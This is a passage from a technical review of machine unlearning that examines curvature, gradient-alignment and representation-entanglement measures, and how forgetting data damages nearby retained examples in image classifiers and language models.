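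Gradient ascent and NPO reduced every reported score to zero, for both forgotten and retained people, when used to remove a tenth of the people in MLLMU-Bench from LLaVA-1.5-7B. AIM lowered the text-overlap score only from 55.4 to 51.7 on retained people, but also only from 57.5 to 49.9 on forgotten people. On ReMem, a benchmark that first ensures the model has memorised the facts, AIM reduced exact answers from 91.7 to 38.3 percent for forgotten people and from 100 to 78.8 percent for retained people. MANU, a pruning method that can still use the retained data, did better for both groups, with 20.0 percent for forgotten people and 98.4 percent for retained people. Each result comes from a single random seed. AIM also uses a different forgetting loss from gradient ascent and NPO, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of its Fisher constraint.

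AIM keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, so it loses information, as the rotated example shows. Its matrix measures movement in the vision features, some of which may not affect any answer. AIM also never updates the matrix during unlearning, although the cosine between the retain diagonals before and after unlearning was only 0.67 to 0.79 on ReMem. Lee and colleagues call this a modest shift, but the entries of such a diagonal cannot be negative, so even unrelated diagonals would tend to have a positive cosine. The stored matrix was therefore probably well out of date by the end. K-FADE, by contrast, re-estimated the curvature before every step on WMDP.

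### Memorised text and general knowledge

Curvature can also indicate which knowledge should be removable with little damage to the rest. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) found that memorisation relies on unusually flat weight directions, although earlier work had found that the loss on a memorised example is unusually sharp. Both can be true because averaging over many examples dilutes curvature that comes from only one. Suppose 1,000 examples each have a curvature of 1 along a shared direction, and one of them is memorised and also has a curvature of 100 along a separate direction. Averaged over all the examples, the curvature is 1 along the shared direction but only 0.1 along the separate one.

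Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, from about 20 million tokens of training text, then deleted the low-curvature components from some of the weight matrices in three layers. This cut the share of a set of memorised passages that the model reproduced word for word from 99.9 to 3.4 percent. For famous quotations, the share fell to 16.1 percent. A method that learns from examples of memorised text lowered the share to 6.0 percent for the passages but only to 60.0 percent for the quotations. Deleting the low-curvature components raised *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss, from 19.0 to 22.8 on ordinary text.

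The language-model results do not show that curvature was necessary. Deleting the smallest singular components of the weights, which requires no data, gave 3.0 and 17.5 percent at a perplexity of 22.5. Curvature had a clearer advantage in an image classifier that had memorised wrong labels for a tenth of its training images. Both edits cut recall of the wrong labels from 81.6 to 3.5 percent, but the curvature edit raised accuracy on new images from 67.0 to 71.7 percent, while the singular-value edit raised it to 67.8.

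The same edit damaged rare knowledge that a developer would want to keep. OLMo-2 retained 95 to 106 percent of its original scores on logical reasoning, but 74 to 86 percent on questions it had to answer from memory and 66 to 74 percent on mathematics. Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points, while accuracy on companies' chief executives dropped by 78 percent. An average over the retain set gives little weight to a direction that only a few retained examples use. An unlearning update can therefore follow directions with low average curvature and still erase the knowledge those examples depend on.

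### Flat minima

If the retain loss curves less in every direction, an update of a given length raises it less. Dividing all the curvatures by ten divides the second-order increase in loss by ten. This is the argument for training a model into a *flat minimum* before unlearning, or for seeking one during it. The usual tool is *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood around the current parameters instead of the loss at a single point. *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) adapts the idea to choosing which parameters to change.

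When a model has fitted both the retain and forget sets closely, the forget loss also rises mainly through its curvature. If both losses are ten times flatter, the step must be about three times as long to forget the same amount, and it does the same damage to retained data. Training for flatness therefore reduces the damage per unit of forgetting only if it flattens the retain loss more than the forget loss along the update.

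The experiments in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025) are consistent with these mixed results. Image classifiers unlearned about 5 percent of their training images and were scored on retain, test and forget accuracy relative to a retrained model. A score of 100 matches retraining, and methods score higher if they forget more than the retrained model does. The table shows average scores over three forget sets from CIFAR-100, unlearned by gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retained data. ASAM is a version of SAM that adapts the neighbourhood to the size of each weight, and the number after each name is the neighbourhood's size.

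| Original training | Ordinary unlearning | Unlearning with ASAM 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 81.8 | 83.1 |
| ASAM 0.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| ASAM 1.0 | 80.4 | 83.7 |
| SAM 0.1 | 72.8 | 78.3 |

Sharpness-aware steps during unlearning helped in every comparison. With ordinary unlearning, training the original model with sharpness-aware steps helped in one setting and hurt in the other two, by up to nine points. On ImageNet, the choice of original training method changed the score by only about one point. Ordinary gradient descent often produced more forgetting than the sharpness-aware version, which scored higher because its models were more accurate on retained and new images.

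Sharp MinMax, Tang and Khanna's most successful method, trains the parameters with the largest forget gradients toward a sharp solution on the forget data. It applies sharpness-aware training on the retained data to the remaining parameters. On ImageNet, with ASAM 1.0 and an ordinarily trained starting model, this raised the score from 84.8 to 87.9. The variant with ordinary gradient descent scored 80.2, so dividing the parameters was not enough on its own.

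## How gradient alignment is measured, and what the numbers can mislead about

The cosine between forget and retain gradients can be near 0 or near 1 for the same model and data, depending on whether a researcher compares single examples or averages, which layers they include and when they measure. Some measures of "entanglement" don't involve gradients.

### Single examples and averages

The simplest measure is the cosine between the mean forget gradient and the mean retain gradient. A high value means gradient ascent on the whole forget set moves the parameters in nearly the direction that raises the average retain loss fastest. Gradient cosines also appear in Liang and Li's study of grokked models, which generalise only long after fitting their training data, and in work on the projection methods OrthoGrad and CURE.

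Alternatively, one can compute a gradient for each example and look at the distribution of cosines across many pairs. If most of the cosines are high, typical examples move the parameters in similar directions. The share of negative cosines shows how often two examples move them in opposing directions, which a mean can hide.

These two measures can differ greatly. Suppose that all example gradients have the same length and that every pair, within a set or across the two sets, has cosine $c$. The means of two sets of $n$ examples then have the cosine

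$$\frac{nc}{1+(n-1)c}$$

This is a calculation from the definition of the cosine, not a published result. For $c = 0.05$ it gives:

| Examples in each set | Cosine of the mean gradients |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 |

Each example's gradient has a part shared by all examples and a part specific to that example. The shared part accounts for only 5 percent of the squared length, but the specific parts point in unrelated directions and largely cancel when the gradients are averaged.

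Both numbers are correct, but they describe different ascent steps. If the gradients have length 1, ascent on a single forget example raises the average retain loss by 0.05 for every 1 it adds to that example's loss. Ascent on the mean loss of all 1,000 forget examples raises the average forget loss by 0.051 and the average retain loss by 0.050 per unit of step size. Low cosines between single examples therefore don't show that a large forget set can be removed harmlessly.

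The cosine of the means also depends on how similar the gradients within each set are. If pairs of gradients have cosine $w$ within each set and $a$ across the sets, the cosine of the means is close to $a/w$ for large sets. With $a = 0.05$ and 1,000 examples in each set, the cosine of the means is 0.98 when $w = 0.05$ but only 0.07 when $w = 0.69$.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, studied a method that makes a language model forget facts about a public figure by training it on invented ones. Many versions of this method generate each false passage independently, so one passage may say Stephen King was born in Beijing and another may say Tokyo. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, fewer than 10 percent of pairs of true passages had gradients with a negative cosine, compared with nearly half of pairs of false passages. When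 Ye and colleagues generated all the false passages from one consistent profile, the mean cosine was 0.694 and almost no pairs were negative.

Each pair comes from a single set, so the figures do not measure alignment between forget and retain data. The gradients also cover only low-rank adapters (small trainable matrices added to a frozen model), and cosines over all the weights could differ. Passages written from one profile may also be more alike in ways other than having consistent facts, so that consistency may not explain the whole increase.

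Training on consistent text lowered accuracy on the people to be forgotten to 38 percent, compared with 49 percent for the original counterfactual text. Accuracy on retained knowledge was about 57 percent in both cases. A mixture with 90 percent consistent text gave higher accuracy on retained knowledge, at 63 percent, but accuracy on the people to be forgotten was 51 percent. More coherent gradients within the forgetting data therefore went with stronger forgetting, but not with higher accuracy on retained knowledge.

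### Layers

One can also compute the cosine separately for each layer. A high value means that the two sets pull that layer's weights the same way. The cosine for the whole model is a weighted sum of the layer cosines:

$$\cos(g_f, g_r) = \sum_{\ell} \frac{\|g_f^{\ell}\| \, \|g_r^{\ell}\|}{\|g_f\| \, \|g_r\|} \, \cos(g_f^{\ell}, g_r^{\ell})$$

Here $g_f^{\ell}$ and $g_r^{\ell}$ are the parts of the forget and retain gradients for layer $\ell$. Layers with large gradients dominate the result, so a layer with small gradients hardly affects it even if its cosine is 1 or −1.

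The difference in weight can be large. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) measured where the gradients lie in ResNet-18, an image classifier with four blocks of layers. When the forget set was one class of CIFAR-10, the last two blocks and the classification layer held about 92 percent of the squared length of the forget gradient (averages for different random seeds ranged from 87 to 99 percent) and about 95 percent of that of the retain gradient. On CIFAR-100, the shares were 81 percent for the forget gradient and 79 percent for the retain gradient.

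With the CIFAR-10 shares, the earlier layers can change the whole-model cosine by at most about 0.06. If the earlier layers had a cosine of 0.9 and the later layers had a cosine of 0, the unweighted average would be 0.45, but the whole-model cosine would be below 0.06.

The 92 percent figure is less striking given that those later layers contain about 94 percent of the network's parameters, according to Habbati and colleagues. If the squared gradient length were spread evenly over all the weights, the figure would be nearly the same. On CIFAR-100, the earlier layers hold about 19 percent of the squared length with 6 percent of the parameters, so their weights have larger gradients on average than those in the later layers. On CIFAR-10, the gradient is somewhat concentrated within the later layers, where the third block holds about 9 percent of the squared length with 19 percent of the parameters.

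Habbati and colleagues use the concentration to explain a result about SalUn, a method that restricts random labelling to the weights with the largest forget gradients. On CIFAR-10, they compared updating the half of the weights that SalUn selects, a random half, and all the weights. Forget accuracy fell to zero in each case, but the forgotten class remained easy to recognise from internal features. Given five example images, a simple classifier on those features identified 93 to 94 percent of other images from the class, compared with 41.5 percent for a retrained model. Since most of the weights are in the later layers, a random half also consists mostly of later weights.

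The same study also measures overlap by comparing which weights have the largest gradients. About 57 percent of the weights SalUn selected for one class were also selected for another class or for the retain set. Two random halves of the weights would share 50 percent, although Habbati and colleagues describe the selections as highly overlapping. Scrambling the labels on the same images gave an overlap of about 81 percent on CIFAR-10, so the selection depends heavily on the images.

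A large gradient in a layer does not mean forgetting must happen there. When Habbati and colleagues froze the last block and the classification layer, leaving only a quarter of the weights trainable, forget accuracy still fell to between 0 and 4 percent. On CIFAR-100, this typically took two or three rounds of training instead of one.

### The G-effect

Cosines between training gradients can be a poor guide for methods that do not use gradient ascent. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, instead take the gradient of whatever objective $L_u$ the unlearning method minimises, and compute its dot product with the gradient of the ordinary loss. They call this the *G-effect*, and it has two versions:

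$$e_r = \nabla L_r \cdot \nabla L_u, \qquad e_u = \nabla L_f \cdot \nabla L_u$$

A negative value means the next small step will raise the corresponding loss, so a good method has a strongly negative $e_u$ and an $e_r$ of zero or above. A positive $e_r$ means the step improves the model on retained data. Under gradient ascent, $e_r = -g_r \cdot g_f$ and $e_u = -\|g_f\|^2$, so the ratio $e_r/e_u$ is, to first order, the increase in retain loss per unit increase in forget loss.

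Wang and colleagues tracked both values over about 60 steps while Llama-2-7B unlearned 5 percent of the authors in TOFU. Under gradient ascent, $e_u$ fell from about 0 to −350,000, and $e_r$ fell on a similar scale. Both later returned towards zero, but the model had not recovered. The G-effect measures the rate of change at one step, so the damage from earlier steps remains when the rate falls.

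Small values of $e_r$ can also add up. A version of NPO that weights individual tokens kept $e_r$ close to zero in these runs, but it lowered extraction strength on retained text from 0.83 to 0.50 in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, even though the benchmark also penalised changes in the model's predictions on retained data.

The G-effect did correctly identify a problem with preference optimisation, which trains the model to give new answers to questions about the forget set. The G-effect indicated that the model forgot only in the early steps and relearned after that. In the benchmark, extraction strength on the forget set rose from 0.77 to 0.84, which means the text had become easier to extract from the model.

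Because the G-effect is not divided by the gradients' lengths, its size is hard to interpret. A value of −350,000 for $e_u$ under gradient ascent corresponds to a forget gradient of length about 590. Wang and colleagues' default settings limit the gradient to length 1 before the optimiser uses it. With that limit, a plain ascent step would raise the forget loss at a rate of about 590 per unit of step size, not 350,000.

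Wang and colleagues also split the G-effect by layer and found the largest values in the first third of the language model. Habbati and colleagues found most of the squared gradient length in the later part of an image classifier. These results do not conflict, because the first is a dot product tracked during unlearning and the second is the squared length of a single gradient before unlearning starts. Wang and colleagues take their result as a sign that unlearning distorts general knowledge stored in early layers, but the G-effect measures only how changes to those layers affect the loss, not what kind of knowledge they hold.

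### Training stage, batch size and optimiser

At an exact minimum of the training loss, the cosine is −1 however much the two sets have in common. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, changes this, because the forget and retain gradients, weighted by each set's share of the data, then sum to whatever vector balances the penalty instead of to zero. Suppose the forget set is a tenth of the data, with gradients

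$$g_f = (1, s), \qquad g_r = \left(-\tfrac{1}{9}, s\right)$$

The first components cancel when weighted, and the second components balance the penalty. The cosine is −1 for $s = 0$, zero for $s = 1/3$ and 0.62 for $s = 1$. These values also come from direct calculation, not a published measurement. Incomplete training leaves a gradient that has the same effect as the penalty, so two saved versions of a model can have very different cosines only because one has converged further.

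Batch size affects the cosine for the same reason averaging does. With $c = 0.05$ in the earlier formula, batches of 16 examples give a cosine of about 0.46, while the two full sets of 1,000 give 0.98. Sampling noise makes both batch gradients longer but, if the batches are independent, doesn't change their expected dot product, so the cosine tends towards zero. Cosines recorded during unlearning therefore tend to understate the alignment between the full sets, and studies with different batch sizes are not directly comparable. Averaging the dot products over many batches avoids this bias.

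The optimiser can reverse the sign of the effect on retain loss. Suppose the forget gradient is (10, 1) and the retain gradient is (1, −5). Their dot product is 5, so a plain ascent step of size $\eta$ on the forget loss raises the retain loss by $5\eta$. Adam divides each gradient entry by a running estimate of its typical size, so its first step keeps little more than each entry's sign. The parameters move by $(\eta, \eta)$, and the retain loss falls by $4\eta$. Wang and colleagues derive the G-effect for small steps of plain gradient descent, but their benchmark uses AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, so the sign of the G-effect may not match the actual change in loss in that benchmark.

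### Measures of representations

Other studies compare the network's activations instead of its gradients, using measures such as the variance entanglement score, maximum mean discrepancy, sliced Wasserstein distance and centred kernel alignment.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, introduced the *variance entanglement score* for unlearning. It divides the spread within the two sets by the separation between them:

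$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_r + \mathrm{Var}_f}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\mu_r - \mu\|^2 + \|\mu_f - \mu\|^2\right)}$$

$\mathrm{Var}_r$ and $\mathrm{Var}_f$ are the average squared distances of the retained and forgotten examples from their own means, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_f$, and $\mu$ is the mean over all the data. Zhao and colleagues compute the score from the activations just before an image classifier's final layer. A higher score means more entanglement. To vary the entanglement, they ranked the training images by distance from the overall mean and took groups of 3,000 from different parts of the ranking as forget sets. On CIFAR-10, the average scores were about 310, 1,077 and 1,612 for the low-, medium- and high-entanglement forget sets.

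The score has no natural upper limit and depends on the sizes of the forget and retain sets. For the same two distributions of activations, it is almost twice as high when the sets are the same size as when the forget set is a tiny share of the data, because the overall mean moves. A score of 1,000 in one experiment is therefore not equivalent to 1,000 in another.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares the whole distributions rather than only their means and spreads. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones:

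$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are activations of retained examples, and $y$ and $y'$ are activations of forgotten ones. A higher value means the two sets are further apart, the opposite of the entanglement score. The result depends on the kernel's bandwidth, which sets how close two points must be to count as similar.

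The *sliced Wasserstein distance* also rises as the sets separate. It projects both sets onto many random lines and, on each line, moves one set of projected points onto the other so that the average squared length of the moves is as small as possible. The squared distance is the mean of these averages over all the lines. It grows with the scale of the activations.

Wybitul and colleagues used these three measures on their Wikipedia models. For each of 1,024 sampled examples, they averaged the final layer's activations over the text and scaled the result to length 1. They reported each score relative to the ordinarily trained model's because the measures have no common scale and their absolute values can't be compared across pairs of subjects. The scores can therefore show that biology is further from history than in the ordinary model, but not how entangled the two subjects are in absolute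 terms.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) normally compares two networks, or two layers, on the same inputs. If the matrices $X$ and $Y$ hold the two sets of activations, with one row per input and the mean of each column subtracted, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the activations match up to rotation and scaling. Habbati and colleagues compared classifiers before and after unlearning on 200 forget images. On CIFAR-10, CKA in the last block was 0.43 to 0.82 after SalUn and 0.06 to 0.21 after retraining. High CKA here means that unlearning changed the representation little, so it is not a measure of overlap between the forget and retain sets. It is also biased upwards for small samples. For two unrelated sets of random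 activations with 512 independent features, 200 inputs give a value of about 0.72.

Two toy cases show how much the set comparisons can differ from one another and from the overlap that matters for gradients. In the first, the retained activations are −1 and +1 and the forgotten ones are −3 and +3. In the second, every retained activation is (10, 1) and every forgotten one is (10, −1).

| Measure | First case | Second case |
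|---|---|---|
| Variance entanglement score | Infinite | 0 |
| MMD², bandwidth 1 | 0.93 | 1.73 |
| Squared sliced Wasserstein distance | 4 | 2 |
| Average cosine between retained and forgotten activations | 0 | 0.98 |

In the first case, the entanglement score is infinite because the means coincide, although no retained point lies on a forgotten one. MMD detects the difference, but with a bandwidth of 100 its squared value would be less than a millionth. In the second case, the first three measures show a separation, but the activations are nearly parallel. The alignment of a layer's weight gradients depends on the dot product of the activations, including the large component that both sets share. If the error signals point in the same direction, the weight gradients have a cosine of 0.98.

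The error signals can also make gradients point in opposite directions even when the representations are entangled. Suppose a forgotten and a retained image produce identical activations but belong to different classes, and the model gives each of the two classes a probability of 0.5. The representations are completely entangled, but the final layer's gradients have a cosine of −1. Separating the final activations does not guarantee orthogonal gradients in earlier layers, because the two images may still activate the same units there.

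## Whether closeness to the forget set predicts damage

If entanglement makes unlearning harder, the same trained model should suffer more when it has to forget data that resemble what it must keep. Zhao and colleagues tested this by keeping the image classifier fixed and unlearning each of the forget sets that they had picked by distance from the mean activation. On CIFAR-100, the low-, medium- and high-entanglement sets had average scores of about 964, 2,831 and 3,877. Zhao and colleagues compared each unlearned model with a retrained one using a "tug-of-war" score:

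$$\mathrm{ToW} = (1 - \Delta_f)(1 - \Delta_r)(1 - \Delta_t)$$

Here $\Delta_f$, $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_t$ are the absolute differences in accuracy between the two models on the forget, retain and test sets. A score of 1 means that the two models have the same accuracy on each set.

Every method scored lower on highly entangled forget sets than on weakly entangled ones. Random labelling and its variant SalUn did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when a forgotten image and a retained image have similar activations, teaching the model a wrong class for the forgotten image also makes it predict that class for the retained one.

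The score does not show how much of the difficulty was collateral damage. A model whose accuracy differs from the retrained model's by 20 points on the forget set and by 5 points on each of the other sets scores 0.72. A model that differs by 20 points on the retain set and by 5 on each of the others gets the same score, although it has done far more collateral damage.

The forget sets may also have differed in how far the model had memorised them. Ranking images by their distance from the mean may sort them by how typical they are, and models tend to memorise atypical images. An image's *memorisation score* is the probability that a model classifies it correctly after training on it, minus the probability after training without it. Zhao and colleagues found that most methods did worse on highly memorised forget sets. An image with a score near zero needs little unlearning, because the original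 model already classifies it much as a model retrained without it would.

### Which retained points suffer in simple models

Comparing individual examples after a single unlearning run avoids this problem because the forget set is the same for all of them. Dolgova and Stich compare examples this way, measuring each prediction against a retrained model's. They use the term *localised collateral forgetting* for damage that concentrates near the forget set.

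They first analyse linear regression, where the answers contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and gradient ascent removes a single point $x_f$. For a retained point $x_q$, the expected squared error exceeds the retrained model's by

$$c \, \sigma^2 (x_q \cdot x_f)^2$$

plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of training examples $n$ grows. The factor $c$ depends on the step size, the number of steps and the length of $x_f$, but not on $x_q$. For feature vectors of equal length, a retained point with a cosine of 0.9 to the forgotten point therefore suffers nine times as much as one with a cosine of 0.3.

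The overlap is squared because ascent moves the retained prediction by an amount proportional to the overlap. Depending on the noise, the prediction moves toward or away from the right answer. These effects nearly cancel on average, so the damage comes from the second-order term, which is the square of the movement. The dot product between the forget and retain gradients also averages close to zero, because it contains the product of two almost uncorrelated residuals. In this model, closeness therefore predicts damage even though the average gradient dot product before unlearning does not.

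For random labelling, Dolgova and Stich analyse logistic regression with at least as many parameters as training examples. The model computes a *logit*, a score that it converts to a probability, with zero meaning 50 percent. They assume that the original and retrained models give the same logits on retained points. Without weight decay, the logit on a retained point then differs from the retrained model's by

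$$\alpha_q^\top \left( z_T - z_0 \right)$$

where $z_0$ and $z_T$ are the logits on the forgotten points before and after unlearning. The coefficients $\alpha_q$ describe the projection of $x_q$ onto the span of the forgotten points, meaning the part of $x_q$ that a weighted sum of their feature vectors can reproduce. Each update adds multiples of these feature vectors to the parameters, so it cannot affect the rest of $x_q$.

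Suppose there is one forgotten point, all feature vectors have length 1, and training on random labels lowers the forgotten point's logit from 4 to 0. If a retained point also starts with a logit of 4 and its overlap with the forgotten point is 0.8, its logit falls to 0.8 and its probability falls from 98 to 69 percent. With an overlap of 0.2, its probability falls only to 96 percent.

When several points are forgotten, a retained point's similarity to any one of them can understate the damage to it. If the forgotten points are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), a retained point at (0.71, 0.71, 0) has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each, but it lies in their span, so its logit reaches zero when both of theirs do.

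### Why training on retained data can miss nearby points

Adding ordinary training on all the retained data can restore the model's outputs on those points but not on unseen points near them. Dolgova and Stich prove this for the same kind of logistic regression, trained to convergence with vanishingly small weight decay. The model has enough parameters to match the retrained model on every retained point and still output 50 percent on every forgotten point, which is the average target under random labels. Part of the error on the forgotten points carries over to unseen points that combine retained and forgotten features.

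For example, let the retained point be (1, 0) and the forgotten point (0.8, 0.6). A retrained model with parameters (4, 0) has a logit of 4 on the retained point and 3.2 on the forgotten one. Random labelling combined with training on the retained point must keep the retained point's logit at 4 and bring the forgotten point's to 0, which requires the parameters (4, −5.33). The table shows the effect on an unseen point at (0.6, 0.8).

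| Point | Retrained model's logit | Logit after random labelling with retained training |
|---|---|---|
| Retained, (1, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Forgotten, (0.8, 0.6) | 3.2 | 0 |
| Unseen, (0.6, 0.8) | 2.4 | −1.87 |

The probability on the unseen point falls from 92 to 13 percent, although the retained point shows no damage. More training on the retained point would change nothing, because the model already fits it.

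Dolgova and Stich attribute the error to *target mismatch*, a difference between what unlearning trains the model to predict for the forgotten points and what a retrained model would predict for them. If the target for the forgotten point were a logit of 3.2 instead of 0, the solution would be (4, 0), the same as the retrained model. Random labels are a bad target here because a retrained model can infer much of the answer from similar retained data.

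### Digits and couches

Dolgova and Stich tested the prediction on the MNIST handwritten digits by removing every 9. Under both gradient ascent and random labelling, digits with representations closer to those of the 9s lost more accuracy relative to retraining. This comparison has only nine points, one for each remaining digit, and digits that resemble a 9 may also be harder to classify for other reasons.

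The CIFAR-100 experiment allows a finer comparison because Dolgova and Stich deleted only half of the couch pictures, leaving the other half in the retain set. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. "Local teacher" is their method, and influence unlearning estimates how retraining would shift the weights.

| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Test couches | Deleted couches |
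|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 99.9 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 68.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 | 70.6 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 73.2 |
| SalUn | 94.3 | 81.2 | 43.0 | 67.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 94.1 | 95.2 | 58.6 | 79.0 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 53.4 |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the whole retain set by only 1.3 points but on the retained couches by 33 points. The model then did slightly worse on the retained couches than on the ones it was meant to forget. Influence unlearning preserved overall retain accuracy even better, but it lowered accuracy on the retained couches by 25 points.

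The damage was concentrated near the forget set but extended beyond it. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the retained couches make up about 250 of 49,750 retained images. By that count, they account for only about one in eight of the retained images that a retrained model would get right but the model gets wrong after gradient ascent. Some of the other misclassified images may also resemble couches. Dolgova and Stich grouped all retained and test images by similarity to the average deleted couch and found the largest losses of accuracy and confidence in the most similar groups.

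The results for the test couches do not clearly fit the theory of retained training. Random labelling left them at 50.2 percent, almost the same as in the retrained model, while the retained couches lost 11 points. If retained training repairs only the examples it uses, the test couches should have done worse. However, random labelling also left the deleted couches at 73.2 percent, so the model still contained information that the retrained model lacked, which may have offset damage to the test couches. Twenty rounds of training may also be too few to reach the solution that the theory describes.

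### Replacing random labels with a local teacher

The local-teacher method is meant to give the deleted couch images more realistic targets. It finds the 1,000 retained images whose representations are most similar to the average representation of the deleted images, and trains a small teacher network on them with their correct labels. The teacher then assigns class probabilities to each deleted image, and the method keeps the three largest. Finally, the original model trains on these probabilities for the deleted images and on the correct labels for the retained images.

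The theory gives a reason for choosing nearby images. With one forgotten point and one retained point to learn from, the error depends on the component of the forgotten feature vector orthogonal to the retained one. If the cosine similarity between the two vectors is $c$, this component makes up $1 - c^2$ of the forgotten vector's squared length, which is 19 percent at $c = 0.9$ and 75 percent at $c = 0.5$.

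The method came closest to matching the retrained model, with an average difference of 2.4 points across forget, retain and test accuracy and a membership inference score. Influence unlearning, the next best, differed by 6.6 points. On the couch images alone, the difference was 4.9 points, compared with 12.4 for the next best method. The method took 227 seconds, about a seventh as long as retraining. Dolgova and Stich report the same pattern after deleting 90 percent of the couches, for five other classes, and on photographs of house numbers with a different type of network.

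They also tested whether the teacher's training images matter:

| Teacher's training images | Teacher's accuracy on deleted couches | Deleted couches after unlearning | Retained couches | Test couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 47.9 | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 |
| Random | 0.3 | 20.0 | 97.6 | 37.6 |
| Farthest | 0.0 | 15.9 | 96.2 | 37.8 |

A teacher trained on nearby images almost matched the retrained model's 47.4 percent accuracy on the deleted couches, and its student, the unlearned model, also came close. The other teachers rarely recognised a couch, and their students' accuracy on couches fell far below the retrained model's. Better targets therefore clearly improved the match with the retrained model on the forget set.

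The evidence that better targets protect neighbouring images is weaker. Accuracy on test couches was about five points higher with the closest images, but the standard deviations across runs ranged from 3.9 to 5.9 points. Accuracy on retained couches was just as high with a random teacher that almost never recognised a deleted couch, so the gain over random labelling, from 88.2 to 97.4 percent, probably has another cause. One possible cause is the optimiser, since the local-teacher method used AdamW with a smaller learning rate and random labelling used ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

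### Similar facts in language models

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) studied how to make language models forget facts from a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by relations such as "capital of". Its method, NEDS, combines NPO with ordinary training on up to ten related facts for each forgotten one. The retained facts used for evaluation were more than three links away from the forgotten answer in the graph. This distance did not guarantee unrelated representations, since the average cosine between the representations of retained and forgotten questions was 0.55.

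After unlearning, the model did worse on retained questions that were more similar to the forgotten ones. The most similar quarter, with an average cosine of 0.61, had an average answer probability of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the least similar quarter, whose average cosine was 0.48. Dahal and colleagues do not report each quarter's probability before unlearning, so the more similar questions may have been harder from the start.

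Damage may not change steadily with similarity either. For Llama-3-8B, the paper gives an average answer probability of 0.852 over all retained questions after NEDS. If the quarters come from the same run, the middle two must average about 0.90, which is higher than both the most similar quarter and the least similar one.

Dahal and colleagues also applied NEDS to RWKU, a benchmark of knowledge about real people. The score on the forgotten people fell from 79.6 to 50.9, and the score on neighbouring knowledge fell from 90.7 to 57.7, while accuracy on a general factual test rose slightly, from 53.5 to 55.3. The damage appears strongly localised, but this could reflect which knowledge the training protected, because the retained training data came from the benchmarks for general ability and included no neighbouring facts.

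*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison by measuring how much text overlap each answer to a retained question lost relative to the original model's answer. Answers lost more overlap when their questions were closer to the forget set in representation space.

One reinforcement-learning method for unlearning penalises a model for stating forgotten facts and rewards it for stating retained ones. Its neighbourhood sampling trains more often on the retained examples closest to the forget set, with the extra weight declining steadily with rank. The table shows the effect on Llama-3-8B with two reinforcement-learning algorithms.

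| Algorithm | Sampling | Forget score (lower is better) | Retain score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Uniform | 24.0 | 61.6 |
| PPO | More from near the forget set | 23.7 | 67.7 |
| GRPO | Uniform | 22.1 | 65.3 |
| GRPO | More from near the forget set | 22.6 | 71.1 |

The retain score rose by about six points with almost no change in forgetting, though it remained well below the original model's 87.6. Closeness was therefore useful for deciding what to protect. Whether closeness caused the losses is less clear, because the retain score measures performance on neighbouring facts, and extra training on similar material could raise it even if closeness were not the cause. The closeness ranking hardly changed during unlearning, with a rank correlation of 0.998, so measuring it once at the start was enough.

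### An image experiment with the opposite pattern

Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, tried to protect similar retained images by choosing which weights to change. They made a CIFAR-10 classifier unlearn a random 5,000 of its 40,000 training images. For each forgotten image, they found the most similar retained image of the same class, giving 4,575 close neighbours.

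The baseline scores each weight by its absolute value times the absolute value of its gradient on the forget set. It resets the neurons with the highest scores, up to 30 percent of all weights, and trains only those weights on the retained images. The "difference" method first subtracts each weight's score on the retain set, so it avoids weights that matter more for retained images. The table shows how many percentage points each method fell short of the retrained model.

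| Method | All retained images | Close neighbours | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget score only | 0.49 | 0.31 | 2.58 |
| Difference, retain score from 5,000 images | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Difference, retain score from all retained images | 0.20 | 0.11 | 1.16 |

The difference method helped on every measure, but the close neighbours were never the worst affected. With the baseline, they lost less accuracy than the retain set as a whole. The paper's discussion gives their drop as 0.49 points, but its table gives 0.31. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that images with close neighbours lie in dense regions, where a model can easily relearn them from similar examples, which rare images lack.

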